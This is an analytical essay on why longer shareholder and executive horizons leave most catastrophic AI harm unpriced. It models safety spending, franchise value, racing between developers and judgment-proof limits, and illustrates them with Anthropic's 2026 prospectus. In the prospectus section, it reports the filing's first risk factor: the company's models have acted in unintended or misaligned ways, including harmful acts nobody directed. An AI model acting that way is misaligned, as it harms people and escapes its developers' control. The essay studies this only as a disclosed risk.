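# The argument that longer investor and executive horizons cannot price catastrophic AI harm

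## What longer horizons are meant to fix, and the argument against them

In corporate finance, short-termism means giving near-term results too much weight relative to distant ones. Critics of the stock market have long blamed it for neglected research and hasty cost-cutting. Now that companies building the most capable AI systems sell shares to the public, some people expect it to lead them to underfund safety work as well. Some proposals would encourage patience by having investors hold their shares for longer, paying executives later, or adopting voting rules that prevent impatient shareholders from overruling executives.

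An argument from law and economics holds that these proposals would not make owners account for the full cost of an AI catastrophe. Longer horizons make owners count distant losses, but only those they will bear themselves. A catastrophe would cost other people more than any owner could pay, and owners would leave the excess out of their calculations whether they looked ahead one quarter or fifty years. Longer horizons may still have many other benefits, even if the argument is right.

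### Short-termism and its remedies

Suppose a project costs $10 million this year and brings in $30 million six years from now. Even discounted at 10% a year, the later sum is worth about $17 million today, so the company should go ahead. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit, and who plans to sell her shares in three years, sees little besides the cost and cancels the project. Investors who understood the project would pay more for the shares at once, which would discourage her from canceling it. The complaint about short-termism therefore depends on investors either not seeing the distant benefit or discounting it too heavily.

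The Harvard law professor Roe (2022), in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, lists the usual symptoms: companies stop investing in good projects, shut down viable research, and buy back their own shares with cash they could use productively. He adds that empirical studies disagree about how much of this happens.

Safety work looks easy to cut when a company is focused on short-term results. It requires immediate spending on salaries, computing time that could have gone to a product, and weeks of testing before a release. Its benefit is mostly an accident that does not happen, perhaps years later, and does not appear in the quarterly accounts. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies still have to please the researchers who build their models but will soon serve the shareholders who own them. It claims that safety practices must take root within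 roughly a year, before stock-market listings and competition make that impossible. The deadline is a guess, but the listings have begun. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made its market debut on 19 November 2026 at a value of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Horizon-lengthening remedies work either by postponing the day on which someone gets their money or by keeping impatient shareholders away from decisions:

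- A tax on share trades makes frequent buying and selling expensive.
- A lower capital gains tax on shares held for years rewards investors who wait.
- A minimum holding period forbids investors to sell before a set date.
- Less frequent financial reporting gives managers fewer quarterly targets to miss.
- Slow vesting hands an executive her shares in instalments over several years.
- Deferred pay holds back part of a bonus until the results behind it have proved sound.
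- A clawback lets a company or regulator take back pay already awarded.
- Limits on shareholder pressure make it harder for investors to push a board around or replace it.
- Protected control leaves the deciding votes with founders or trustees, whoever owns the rest of the company.

The European Commission considered incentives for long-term shareholding, less quarterly reporting, and common rules on directors' duties, according to ECMI's *Are European listed corporations short-termist?*

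### Two faults that look alike

An external cost, or externality, is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. Roe's example is his own drive to work. He gets the convenience, while the damage from the exhaust spreads over everyone, and his own share of it is close to nothing. He could therefore think far ahead and still choose to drive. Internalizing the cost means making him bear it, for instance through a petrol tax, so that he takes it into account.

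Companies commit both faults, often at the same time, and public debate tends to confuse them. Suppose a factory owner skimps on maintaining her boiler. In five years it bursts, she pays for a new one, and she wishes she had spent the money earlier. This is short-termism, because she ignored a loss to herself that was distant. Suppose she also lets the boiler's smoke drift over the town. She may run the factory for fifty years and never regret it, because the smoke harms her neighbours rather than her. A more patient owner would maintain the boiler, but patience would give her no financial reason to filter the smoke.

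Roe, Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission's Sustainable Corporate Governance Report*, distinguished short horizons from harm to others. They were criticizing a study that the consultancy EY had written for the Commission, which treated damage to the climate and to workers as a consequence of short horizons. The critics answered that fixing one problem may worsen the other. EY took high payouts to shareholders as a sign of short-termism, and by that measure the oil and gas industry was among the most short-termist. A policymaker who followed this logic would press oil companies to pay out less and invest more, which could well mean more drilling. The critics also gave the Mafia as an example of an organization whose long-term outlook has no merit.

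The same point applies to AI. A company whose investors will wait ten years for a return can use that time for safety research or for building larger models, and the longer horizon alone gives it no reason to choose the research.

The two faults also differ in who has a reason to fix them. Roe and colleagues point out that short-termism mainly hurts the companies that practice it, so those companies and their national governments already have a motive to act. An industry that harms outsiders has no such motive, because it profits from leaving things alone. Roe therefore thinks that confusing the two faults does harm. If voters and politicians believe that longer horizons will protect the climate, they feel less pressure to pass a carbon tax, which is unpopular but might work.

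A harder case is a company that releases a slow poison and ignores a lawsuit that could come in thirty years. Roe argues that the company does this mostly because it will probably never have to pay, not because it is short-sighted. After thirty years, the company may have dissolved, the cause of each illness may be impossible to prove, or the legal deadline for suing may have passed. A perfectly patient owner would make the same estimate. The delay shifts a cost that the company might have borne onto the victims.

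Roe accepts that longer horizons can prevent some harms. If a harmful act brings a quick profit but later costs the company more than it gained, in present value, the fault is short-termism, and a longer view would prevent the act. Longer horizons can therefore protect outsiders when harming them costs the company fines, lost customers or a ruined reputation. How much of the cost of a harm falls on the company is an empirical question, and the answer varies by type of harm.

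### The premises

For AI, the argument starts with Weil (2024), who claims in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that training and releasing frontier AI systems, the most capable of the day, creates risks that their developers do not bear. One is the risk that a system helps terrorists build a biological weapon. Weil calls this a negative externality and treats it as the core problem for policy. The argument combines this claim with what Roe says about horizons.

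1. A longer horizon changes the weight that owners and executives give to their own later gains and losses, and changes nothing else.
2. Those losses have a ceiling.
3. Catastrophic and existential harms go far above the ceiling, and the excess falls on third parties.
4. Therefore the largest part of the harm stays uncounted, however patient the owners become.

The ceiling on losses comes partly from law. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so victims who win a judgment against a company cannot take its shareholders' houses. The company can pay only what it has. An executive can lose her job, her shares and any pay that is clawed back.

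Catastrophic harm here means harm on the scale of a pandemic or the loss of critical infrastructure, after which courts and markets still work. Existential harm means human extinction or a permanent collapse, after which no one can sue, pay or collect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Roe gives a banking example with the same structure, in which executives are paid in company stock over the long run. Running the bank riskily earns them a million dollars in most years and occasionally costs the economy a trillion. They still take the risk because they bear only a tiny part of that loss. If their shares are worth $20 million (an invented figure) and they lose all of it when the bank fails, their loss is 0.002% of the damage. An impatient executive might count only half of the $20 million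 because the crash seems far off, while a patient one counts all of it. Neither has a reason, as an investor, to count any damage beyond that.

The conclusion concerns only how much of the harm owners count. They might still take a cheap precaution to avoid their own small share of it. At least one of the argument's premises is also disputed.

The claim that a longer horizon changes only the weight on owners' own losses assumes that owners and managers care only about those losses. Supporters of public-benefit charters and founder control dispute this, saying that some people who run AI companies do care what happens to outsiders and that protection from impatient shareholders gives them room to act on that concern. Roe himself says that two things stop a company from pushing costs onto others, namely executives' consciences and regulation that makes the company pay.

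Critics respond to the cap on owners' losses by pointing to future profits. A leading AI company that caused a disaster would lose decades of earnings as well as the money already in the business, and the more patient its owners are, the larger that loss seems to them. On this view, losses are still capped, but the cap may be high enough to make owners careful.

Two further replies rest on the claim that the harm would not fall only on third parties. The first is that owners and executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have the strongest personal reason to avoid one. The second is that a universal owner, an investor with holdings across nearly the whole economy, would bear much of the damage from one company's catastrophe through the rest of its portfolio.

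Advocates of stronger liability can accept all of this as a description of present law and still argue that longer horizons could help. Lawmakers can change what a company must pay and when, for instance by charging it for dangerous risks before a catastrophe happens. Once such a charge exists, longer horizons become useful, because a bill that may arrive in ten years deters only people who look that far ahead.

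### A prospectus as illustration

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Risks take up about 30% of its 240,000 words, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The first of the 88 risk factors is that the company's models have acted in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again, including by harmful acts that nobody directed, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic also acknowledges that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes that phrase alongside a warning that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

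The document describes at great length how these dangers could hurt Anthropic's owners. The passages quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* tend to end with harm to the company. Models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could prompt regulators to act against the company, hurt its reputation and "adversely affect our business". A serious accident at another AI company could do the same by turning the public against the whole industry. The injury to the people in the accident counts only insofar as it would affect Anthropic.

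Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects in Fortune that the prospectus leaves out the harm Anthropic's products do to everyone else. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects and report on them periodically. He thinks its reports so far cover its efforts better than the results. He suggests drawing on a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with Oxfam. The cases he cites from it include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills faded through reliance on an algorithm.

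The omission proves nothing about motives. Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could hurt their investment, and a prospectus serves that purpose. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company whose founders lay awake over human extinction would still have to describe it to shareholders as a risk to the shares. (thezvi, who read the filing closely, does complain that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. That is a criticism of candour, and a separate matter.)

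Chakravorti's own case involves both faults. His examples are ordinary external costs, not catastrophes, and he wants them disclosed partly because the bill "could one day land on those same shareholders". A patient investor has reason to read his second document carefully if shareholders will eventually bear the costs. Otherwise she can value the shares as before, because she learns about other people's losses but doesn't have to pay for them.

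## What patience changes in a company's choice of safety

Whether patient owners would still ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how large that harm would be, how much of it could fall on the owners, and how heavily they discount the future. A simple model combines these factors and shows which of them a longer horizon can change.

### The model

A company chooses an amount x to spend on safety. A catastrophe happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and each extra dollar usually lowers it by less than the dollar before. A catastrophe would do total harm worth H, counting everyone affected. Suppose at first that it would happen immediately, so nobody needs to discount anything.

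One more dollar spent on safety lowers the probability by −p′(x), where p′(x), the slope of the curve, is negative. This saves society −p′(x)·H in expected harm. The dollar is worth spending as long as it saves more than a dollar, so the best amount for society is the x at which −p′(x)·H = 1.

The owners stand to lose less than H. They may pay nothing, because nobody can prove what caused the harm or because the company wins in court. The chance that they do have to pay is q. Limited liability also caps their loss at E, the value of their shares, so when they have to pay, they lose the smaller of H and E, or min(H, E). The extra dollar of safety therefore saves the owners at most −p′(x)·q·min(H, E).

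Now put the catastrophe T years in the future. Society divides its loss by (1 + s) raised to the power T, where s is its yearly discount rate. The owners do the same with their own rate, r. Dividing the owners' expected loss by society's gives the share of harm counted:

share = q × min(H, E)/H × ((1 + s)/(1 + r))^T

Patience lowers r, which raises the last factor. That factor equals 1 when owners discount exactly as society does. If a boiler's owner would bear all the harm from its bursting, the other two factors also equal 1, and patience alone makes her as careful as she should be. In a catastrophe, E may be a small fraction of H, and lowering r does not change that fraction if E stays the same.

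E measures what the owners lose, which can be far more than the victims receive. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, of which $100 billion is cash and the rest is investors' expectation of future profits. If a catastrophe drives away its customers and the government shuts it down, the owners lose $1.5 trillion, but the victims share only the $100 billion in cash. The larger figure matters for deterrence. Compensating the victims out of taxes would help them without adding to the owners' loss. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, accordingly treats underdeterrence and undercompensation as separate failures, though he traces both to companies that cannot pay for all the damage they do. The owners of an AI company with too little cash to compensate the victims of a pandemic might still have a great deal to lose.

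The model leaves out one private reward for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. The developer therefore earns a return on safety even if no catastrophe ever threatens, and competition among its customers generally increases its investment in safety. But customers pay to avoid their own losses, such as a database deleted by a coding tool, and have much less reason to pay extra to lower the odds of a pandemic that harms other people.

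### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A catastrophe 20 years from now would do $15 trillion of harm. For comparison, Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, its owners have a 50% chance of having to pay, and society discounts at 3% a year.

The harm to society amounts to about $8.3 trillion in today's money. The owners expect to lose half of $1.5 trillion, or $750 billion. If they discount that loss at 10%, it comes to $111 billion today, or about 1.3% of the harm. If they discount it at 3%, it comes to $415 billion, or 5%. Greater patience nearly quadruples the share of the harm they count but still leaves out 95% of it. The share would rise further only if the owners cared more about the distant future than society does.

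That 5% doesn't mean that the owners would buy 5% of the safety society wants. The first safety measures are usually the most effective, and even a small stake may justify them. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if the company spends nothing, and every $7 billion of safety spending halves the chance that remains. Each decision-maker would spend until another dollar saved less than a dollar:

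| Who decides | Loss counted, in today's money | Spending on safety | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners discounting at 10% | $111 billion | $1 billion | 9.1% |
| Owners discounting at 3% | $415 billion | $14 billion | 2.4% |
| Society discounting at 3% | $8.3 trillion | $45 billion | 0.12% |

Here patience cuts the risk by almost three quarters, and outsiders get most of the benefit. Longer horizons therefore do a lot of good even though patient owners count only 5% of the harm. That small share is also why they still accept twenty times as much risk as society would.

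The result is much worse if the available precautions are large and all-or-nothing. Eliminating a 10% risk is worth at most a tenth of the loss that the decision-maker counts. That tenth is $11 billion for the impatient owners, $42 billion for the patient ones and $830 billion for society. Suppose the only effective precaution is to hold a model back for a year, at a cost of $100 billion in lost revenue. Society would want the delay, but neither set of owners would agree to it.

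### Patience also makes the company more valuable

The example held the company's value at $1.5 trillion while its owners became more patient. In standard finance, though, shares are worth the present value of their expected profits, so investors who discount the future less will value the same company more highly. A company that earns $150 billion a year forever is worth $150 billion divided by the discount rate, which is $1.5 trillion at 10% and $5 trillion at 3%.

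A company's franchise value is the future profit it would lose if it failed. With $5 trillion of franchise value at stake, the patient owners' share of the harm rises from 5% to about 17%. They would spend $26 billion on safety, leaving a risk of 0.7%. They would also agree to the year's delay, because removing a 10% risk would be worth $138 billion to them.

A defender of patience could also argue that the 50% chance of having to pay fits lawsuits best, and that a company can fail without losing in court. Customers might leave, the government might withdraw its permission to operate, or its best researchers might resign. If a catastrophe were certain to destroy the company in one of these ways or another, the owners' share would double to 33%. At a discount rate of 1%, the company would be worth $15 trillion, as much as the harm, so the ceiling on the owners' losses would no longer matter.

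Remedies that lengthen horizons probably couldn't push the rate down that far. Much of the return that shareholders demand compensates them for risk, and forcing them to keep their shares for ten years doesn't make the company's profits any safer. They might even demand a higher return because they cannot sell. But the reply doesn't require a rate of 1%, only that owners with a valuable future take care not to lose it. Economists have studied that claim in banking for decades.

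The US government insured bank deposits at a fixed price, so a bank could gamble with depositors' money and leave much of the loss to the insurer. Yet the system seemed to work well for most of fifty years, and serious trouble began only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested one explanation for this timing, that growing competition had reduced banks' charter value (the banking term for franchise value) and that banks with less to lose made riskier investments and held less capital. The working paper version, Keeley (1988), used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. According to Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Keeley found that risk rose as charter values fell.

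Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the idea into a model. In each period a bank chooses between prudent loans and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return, but the bank makes more money if it succeeds. If it fails, the insurer repays the depositors and a regulator closes the bank. The bank therefore stays prudent as long as

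extra profit from one period's gamble < chance of failure × discounted franchise value

The right-hand side grows as the bank becomes more patient. In the limit, a perfectly farsighted bank would never risk its whole future for a gain that lasts one period. This strongly supports the finance reply. The bank in the model protects the insurer's money only because it wants to stay in business.

In the same model, however, enough competition shrinks franchise values until every bank gambles. Capital requirements can also backfire. They encourage prudence by forcing owners to put more of their own money at risk, but they also reduce profit every year, which lowers the franchise value. Hellmann and colleagues show that for a sufficiently farsighted bank the second effect is larger, so the requirement makes gambling more attractive. An expensive safety rule might affect a patient AI company in the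 same way, though that is an extrapolation from a model of banks.

Later research found that the link between franchise value and prudence varies. Furlong and Kwan found that among American banks from 1986 to 2003, franchise value restrained risk-taking strongly in the earlier years, when it was low on average, and less in the later ones, when it was much higher. They think regulators and lenders were restraining some of the risk-taking by then. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, point out that lenders will lend more to a profitable bank, which lets it take risks on a larger scale. They say this fits some of the differences between banks before the 2008 crisis. AI companies have similar opportunities. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power by thezvi's count, and a company that investors valued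 less could hardly have done so.

Two features of the banking model do not carry over easily to AI. In the model, a regulator inspects every bank at the end of each period and closes any that cannot repay its depositors, but no authority is certain to close an AI company whose model contributed to a disaster. The second feature, which matters more for patience, is that the bank's gamble pays off for only one period.

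### One-off gains and lasting ones

Suppose a company worth E is considering a risky release that would add G to its value if it succeeded and destroy the company if it failed. Owners who care only about money will go ahead if the chance of success times (E + G) is greater than E. The highest chance of failure they will tolerate is therefore G/(E + G).

Suppose the gain is a single payment of $300 billion. Owners who discount at 10% value the company at $1.5 trillion and will tolerate a 16.7% chance of losing everything. Owners who discount at 3% value it at $5 trillion and will tolerate a 5.7% chance. The more patient owners accept about a third of the risk, which is consistent with the banking model.

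If the gain is instead a permanent 20% rise in profits, or $30 billion a year forever, it is worth $300 billion at a 10% discount rate, and the tolerated risk is again 16.7%. At 3%, the company is worth $5 trillion and the gain $1 trillion, so the tolerated risk is still 16.7%. It is the same at any discount rate because the owners are risking one stream of future profits to win another, and patience raises the value of both in the same proportion.

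Real gains may last for a while and then fade, or take years to arrive. The table gives the tolerated risk for several invented cases, in each of which the company runs the risk today:

| What success brings | Owners discounting at 10% | Owners discounting at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion once | 16.7% | 5.7% |
| $30 billion a year for five years | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| $30 billion a year forever | 16.7% | 16.7% |
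| $30 billion a year forever, starting after ten years | 7.2% | 13.0% |

The last row should worry anyone who hopes that patient investors will restrain AI companies. If the reward is permanent but distant, patient investors tolerate nearly twice as much risk as impatient ones, because the wait deters them less.

All of these figures ignore harm to anyone outside the company. Suppose failure would also cost other people $15 trillion straight away. A society that discounted at 3%, and counted the permanent rise in profits as a full benefit to itself, would tolerate a risk of 4.8% instead of 16.7%. (Benefits to customers would raise that limit somewhat.)

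AI developers are mostly pursuing gains they expect to last. A more capable model brings in revenue and helps its developer build the next one. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Friedman lists the plausible rewards for reaching the market first with a highly sophisticated model: a disproportionate share of customers, easier access to capital, and perhaps geopolitical leverage.

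At its stock market debut, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect profits far larger than today's, and those profits depend on further advances. The franchise value that is supposed to make the owners careful therefore consists largely of expected profits from the risky activity itself. If the company stopped building more capable models, much of that value would disappear even without a catastrophe.

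The gain from rushing a release would be more like a single payment if no lead lasted long. Customers might switch to whichever model was best that month, or rivals might copy every advance within a quarter. Rushing would then bring in some extra revenue for a short time, and patient owners would hesitate to risk decades of profit for it. Current competition is somewhat like this. According to thezvi, Anthropic had a rough patch against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with its next major model. A company that already dominated its market would also have little to gain from rushing.

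Patience should also curb ordinary short-termism, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that managers of AI companies put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. Patience helps less when a company takes a risk because it believes that whoever builds the most capable systems first will stay ahead permanently.

### Racing with rivals

So far, the company could decline a risk and keep its earnings, but a company with rivals may not have that option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose a careful company would permanently lose half its profits, while a bold one would gain 20%. The choice is now between 0.5E for certain and 1.2E with some chance of losing it all, and owners will tolerate a risk of up to 58%, again regardless of the discount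 rate.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of such a race comes from impatience. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The faster they go, the less time safety research has to catch up. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept the delay.

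If the three companies decided jointly, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company racing on its own would accept the delay only if it lowered the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.50 from ignoring the danger that the company's speed creates for the other two, and 7.5 from competing for the prize.

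These companies are already patient, since Gan assumes they discount at only 3% a year. Under the formula, if everything else stayed the same, each company would demand a reduction of about 10 points for a month's delay at a discount rate of 10% a year, and would still demand 7.5 points with no discounting. The contest part depends on the size of the prize relative to the companies' total value, so it wouldn't change if patience raised both in the same proportion.

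If the three companies race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they decide jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Making every racing company put a quarter of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to 54%, because the companies respond by speeding up their other research.

Gan's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. Gan acknowledges that this choice is the main reason the contest accounts for so much of the 8.3. The model also counts only the companies' own losses, so even their joint decision ignores harm to everyone else.

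Patience helps more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and danger begins when the leading company's technology gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, which is the only loss they count. They can still sometimes hold each other to a safe pace, because each has reason to slow down if the other will. Greater patience makes this easier when the danger grows during the race, because patient companies give more weight to the end of the race, when the danger is greatest.

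In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience has no effect if the danger stays the same however far technology has outrun safety. Restraint then depends on whether the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra growth in profits that the companies get from racing. If racing makes profits grow ten percentage points faster each year, two companies facing a 5% yearly risk of ruin could not keep to a safe pace, whatever their discount rate. Everyone else would find a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe appalling. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies took losses to society into account.

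Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that the harm from a catastrophe does not affect a company's choice between waiting and deploying, however large the harm or patient the competitors. In this model the winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe hurts both competitors equally, whoever causes it. A company that waits gets no protection, because its rival will go ahead and may cause the same disaster. The harm therefore counts equally against waiting and deploying, so it cancels out.

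The models differ mainly in how rivals respond. Tan assumes that the other side is already speeding ahead and that second place is worth about nothing. The second assumption doesn't fit the current market, where Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in a quarter when it struggled against OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can reward each other's restraint, but only if they can see it. The longer a company can keep a new AI model secret before releasing it, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it becomes to maintain a safe pace.

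Anthropic has said that it favors slowing frontier AI development, but thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Gan's calculations suggest that one company's restraint would achieve much less than a rule for all companies. A patient shareholder has little financial reason to object to Anthropic's position, because if it slowed down alone, she would give up part of a lasting gain and still be exposed to the risks its rivals were taking.

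## Damages larger than a company can pay

Someone who owes $100,000 in damages but owns only $30,000 will treat the debt as if it were $30,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay the full damages and so is not deterred by the part he cannot pay. The example comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which analyzes how this limit affects safety. The same limit applies to companies. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

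In the previous section's model, the same limit caps the owners' loss at E, the value of their shares. How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the largest plausible harms relative to developers' assets, which have grown enormously since 2023.

### Why care falls

Shavell's model has the same x, p(x) and H as the one in the previous section, with x now the amount an injurer spends on care. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

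x + p(x)·H

Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any accident he causes, however careful he was. If his assets A are smaller than H, he can pay only A. An injurer who cares only about his average outcome therefore minimizes

x + p(x)·A

A potential injurer with fewer assets saves less by preventing an accident, so he takes less care. Below a certain level of assets, he takes none.

Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if his care fell short of a standard set by the court, which Shavell assumes is the best level for society. Meeting the standard frees him from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. Some injurers who could not pay for the whole harm will therefore still meet the standard.

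Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm soon after its release, and every $7 billion spent on safety halves the chance that remains. Society would want the developer to spend $23 billion. These invented figures give the following results:

| What the company can lose | Spending under strict liability | Risk that remains | Spending under negligence | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
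| $50 billion | nothing | 10% | nothing | 10% |
| $200 billion | $7 billion | 5% | $7 billion | 5% |
| $400 billion | $14 billion | 2.5% | $23 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | $23 billion | 1% | $23 billion | 1% |

The difference between the rules matters for the company with $400 billion. Ignoring the negligence standard would cost it $24 billion, made up of $14 billion in safety spending and $10 billion in expected damages. Meeting the standard would cost $23 billion, so it does better by complying. The company with $200 billion ignores the standard because doing so costs it only $17 billion in all.

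A weakness of negligence, which the table does not show, is that a company that meets the standard of care has no financial reason to ask whether it should release the system at all. It would pay nothing for a $1 trillion disaster, even though its precautions still leave a 1% chance of one. The rule also requires the court to know how much care was appropriate, and a court judging a new kind of AI system would have few past accidents to learn from.

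The advantage of negligence over strict liability also depends on treating care as effort rather than spending. MacMinn (2002) showed in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money. If a disaster bankrupts a company, the company would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety is in effect cheaper for it. But the discount is only as large as the chance of the disaster. If that chance is 1%, a dollar of safety effectively costs 99 cents, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the effect as unimportant for rare catastrophes.

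### Indifference beyond ruin

The limit also distorts which dangers a company tries to avoid. Once a disaster is large enough to take everything the company has, its owners lose no more if the damage is a hundred times greater. A company with $200 billion has no financial reason to pay for a measure that would shrink a possible $5 trillion disaster to $1 trillion.

A company with only $200 billion to lose may even prefer the more dangerous of two plans. Suppose one way of releasing a model has a 2% chance of doing $150 billion of harm, and another has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $3 billion under the first plan and $100 billion under the second. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay the full $3 billion under the first plan but only $2 billion (1% of $200 billion) under the second, so it would choose the second. If both disasters would happen in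 the same year, a more patient company would make the same choice, because a lower discount rate raises both expected losses in the same proportion.

### Which developers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tests whether the leading developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. That figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company, not an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

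Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily on their mid-2025 finances, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably failed. Their assets were mostly algorithms, reputation and staff knowledge, which are hard to sell in bankruptcy. Key staff can also leave for a rival, because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

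The outcome in the cases in between depended on whether investors would rescue the company. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might have been able to raise the money. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, and its backers might have either invested more or rushed to sell. Elon Musk's xAI looked safer, partly because of his personal fortune, though limited liability meant he would not have had to spend that fortune on the victims.

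Anthropic would now pass the test, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, more than six times the amount in the test. In its stock market listing, the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and it planned to place another $26 billion of shares privately, according to WGCU. Together, these sales would add about $105 billion, bringing the total to roughly $237 billion before fees and the autumn's spending.

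Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) puts the total at $901 billion, with payments running to 2045. The commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

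Most of these bills are due years from now, and growing revenue is supposed to cover them. In ordinary times they do not stop Anthropic from paying a $20 billion judgment. But Anthropic would still owe the money after a disaster that drove customers away. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, about a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. The company made a small operating loss in that quarter. If it lost half its revenue and could not cut its costs, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter before paying any victims.

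### Who collects first

If claims against a company far exceed what it can pay, it will probably file for bankruptcy. American law then sets the order of payment. Lenders who hold collateral take the value of that collateral. The remaining money goes first to the costs of the bankruptcy itself, and then to certain favoured claims, such as taxes and a limited amount of unpaid wages. Unsecured creditors divide whatever is left in proportion to what the company owes them. Accident victims ordinarily belong to this group, along with suppliers whose contracts the company has broken. Shareholders receive something only if everyone else has been paid in full.

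Suppose an AI developer with $237 billion in assets owes $1 trillion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers for cancelled computing contracts. (Suppliers could claim less than the contracts' full value if they found other customers for the computers.) Every creditor would get about 18 cents on the dollar, so the victims would share $182 billion. If the developer had also pledged its assets as collateral for a $100 billion loan and spent the money, the lender would be repaid in full first, and the victims would share only $105 billion.

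Anthropic may take on more debt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the company would like to borrow at some point, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Whether this would hurt future victims depends on the terms. Ordinary bonds would rank equally with victims' claims, while loans backed by collateral would rank ahead of them.

The order of payment determines how much the victims recover, but it makes little difference to the owners, who lose everything in any of these cases. Debt weakens deterrence when a company borrows and pays the money out as dividends, because the owners then have less in the company to lose. Courts can sometimes reverse these dividends, but mainly when the company was already insolvent or the dividend made it so.

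### Why victims cannot seize market value

Anthropic's market value is much larger than its cash. Its valuation at listing was $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued, and about $1.1 trillion without them. Including those shares, its value passed $2 trillion when trading opened.

Victims cannot collect the company's market value, because the company does not hold it as money and a disaster could destroy the expectation of profit it is based on. The share price moves a great deal even without a disaster. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell from $115.10 on their first day to $73.85 six days later, then reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, valuing the company at about $1.63 trillion.

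A company can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares, as Anthropic did in November. That becomes difficult when it owes more than it is worth. Most of the new investors' money would go to the victims and other creditors, so investors would pay very little for the shares.

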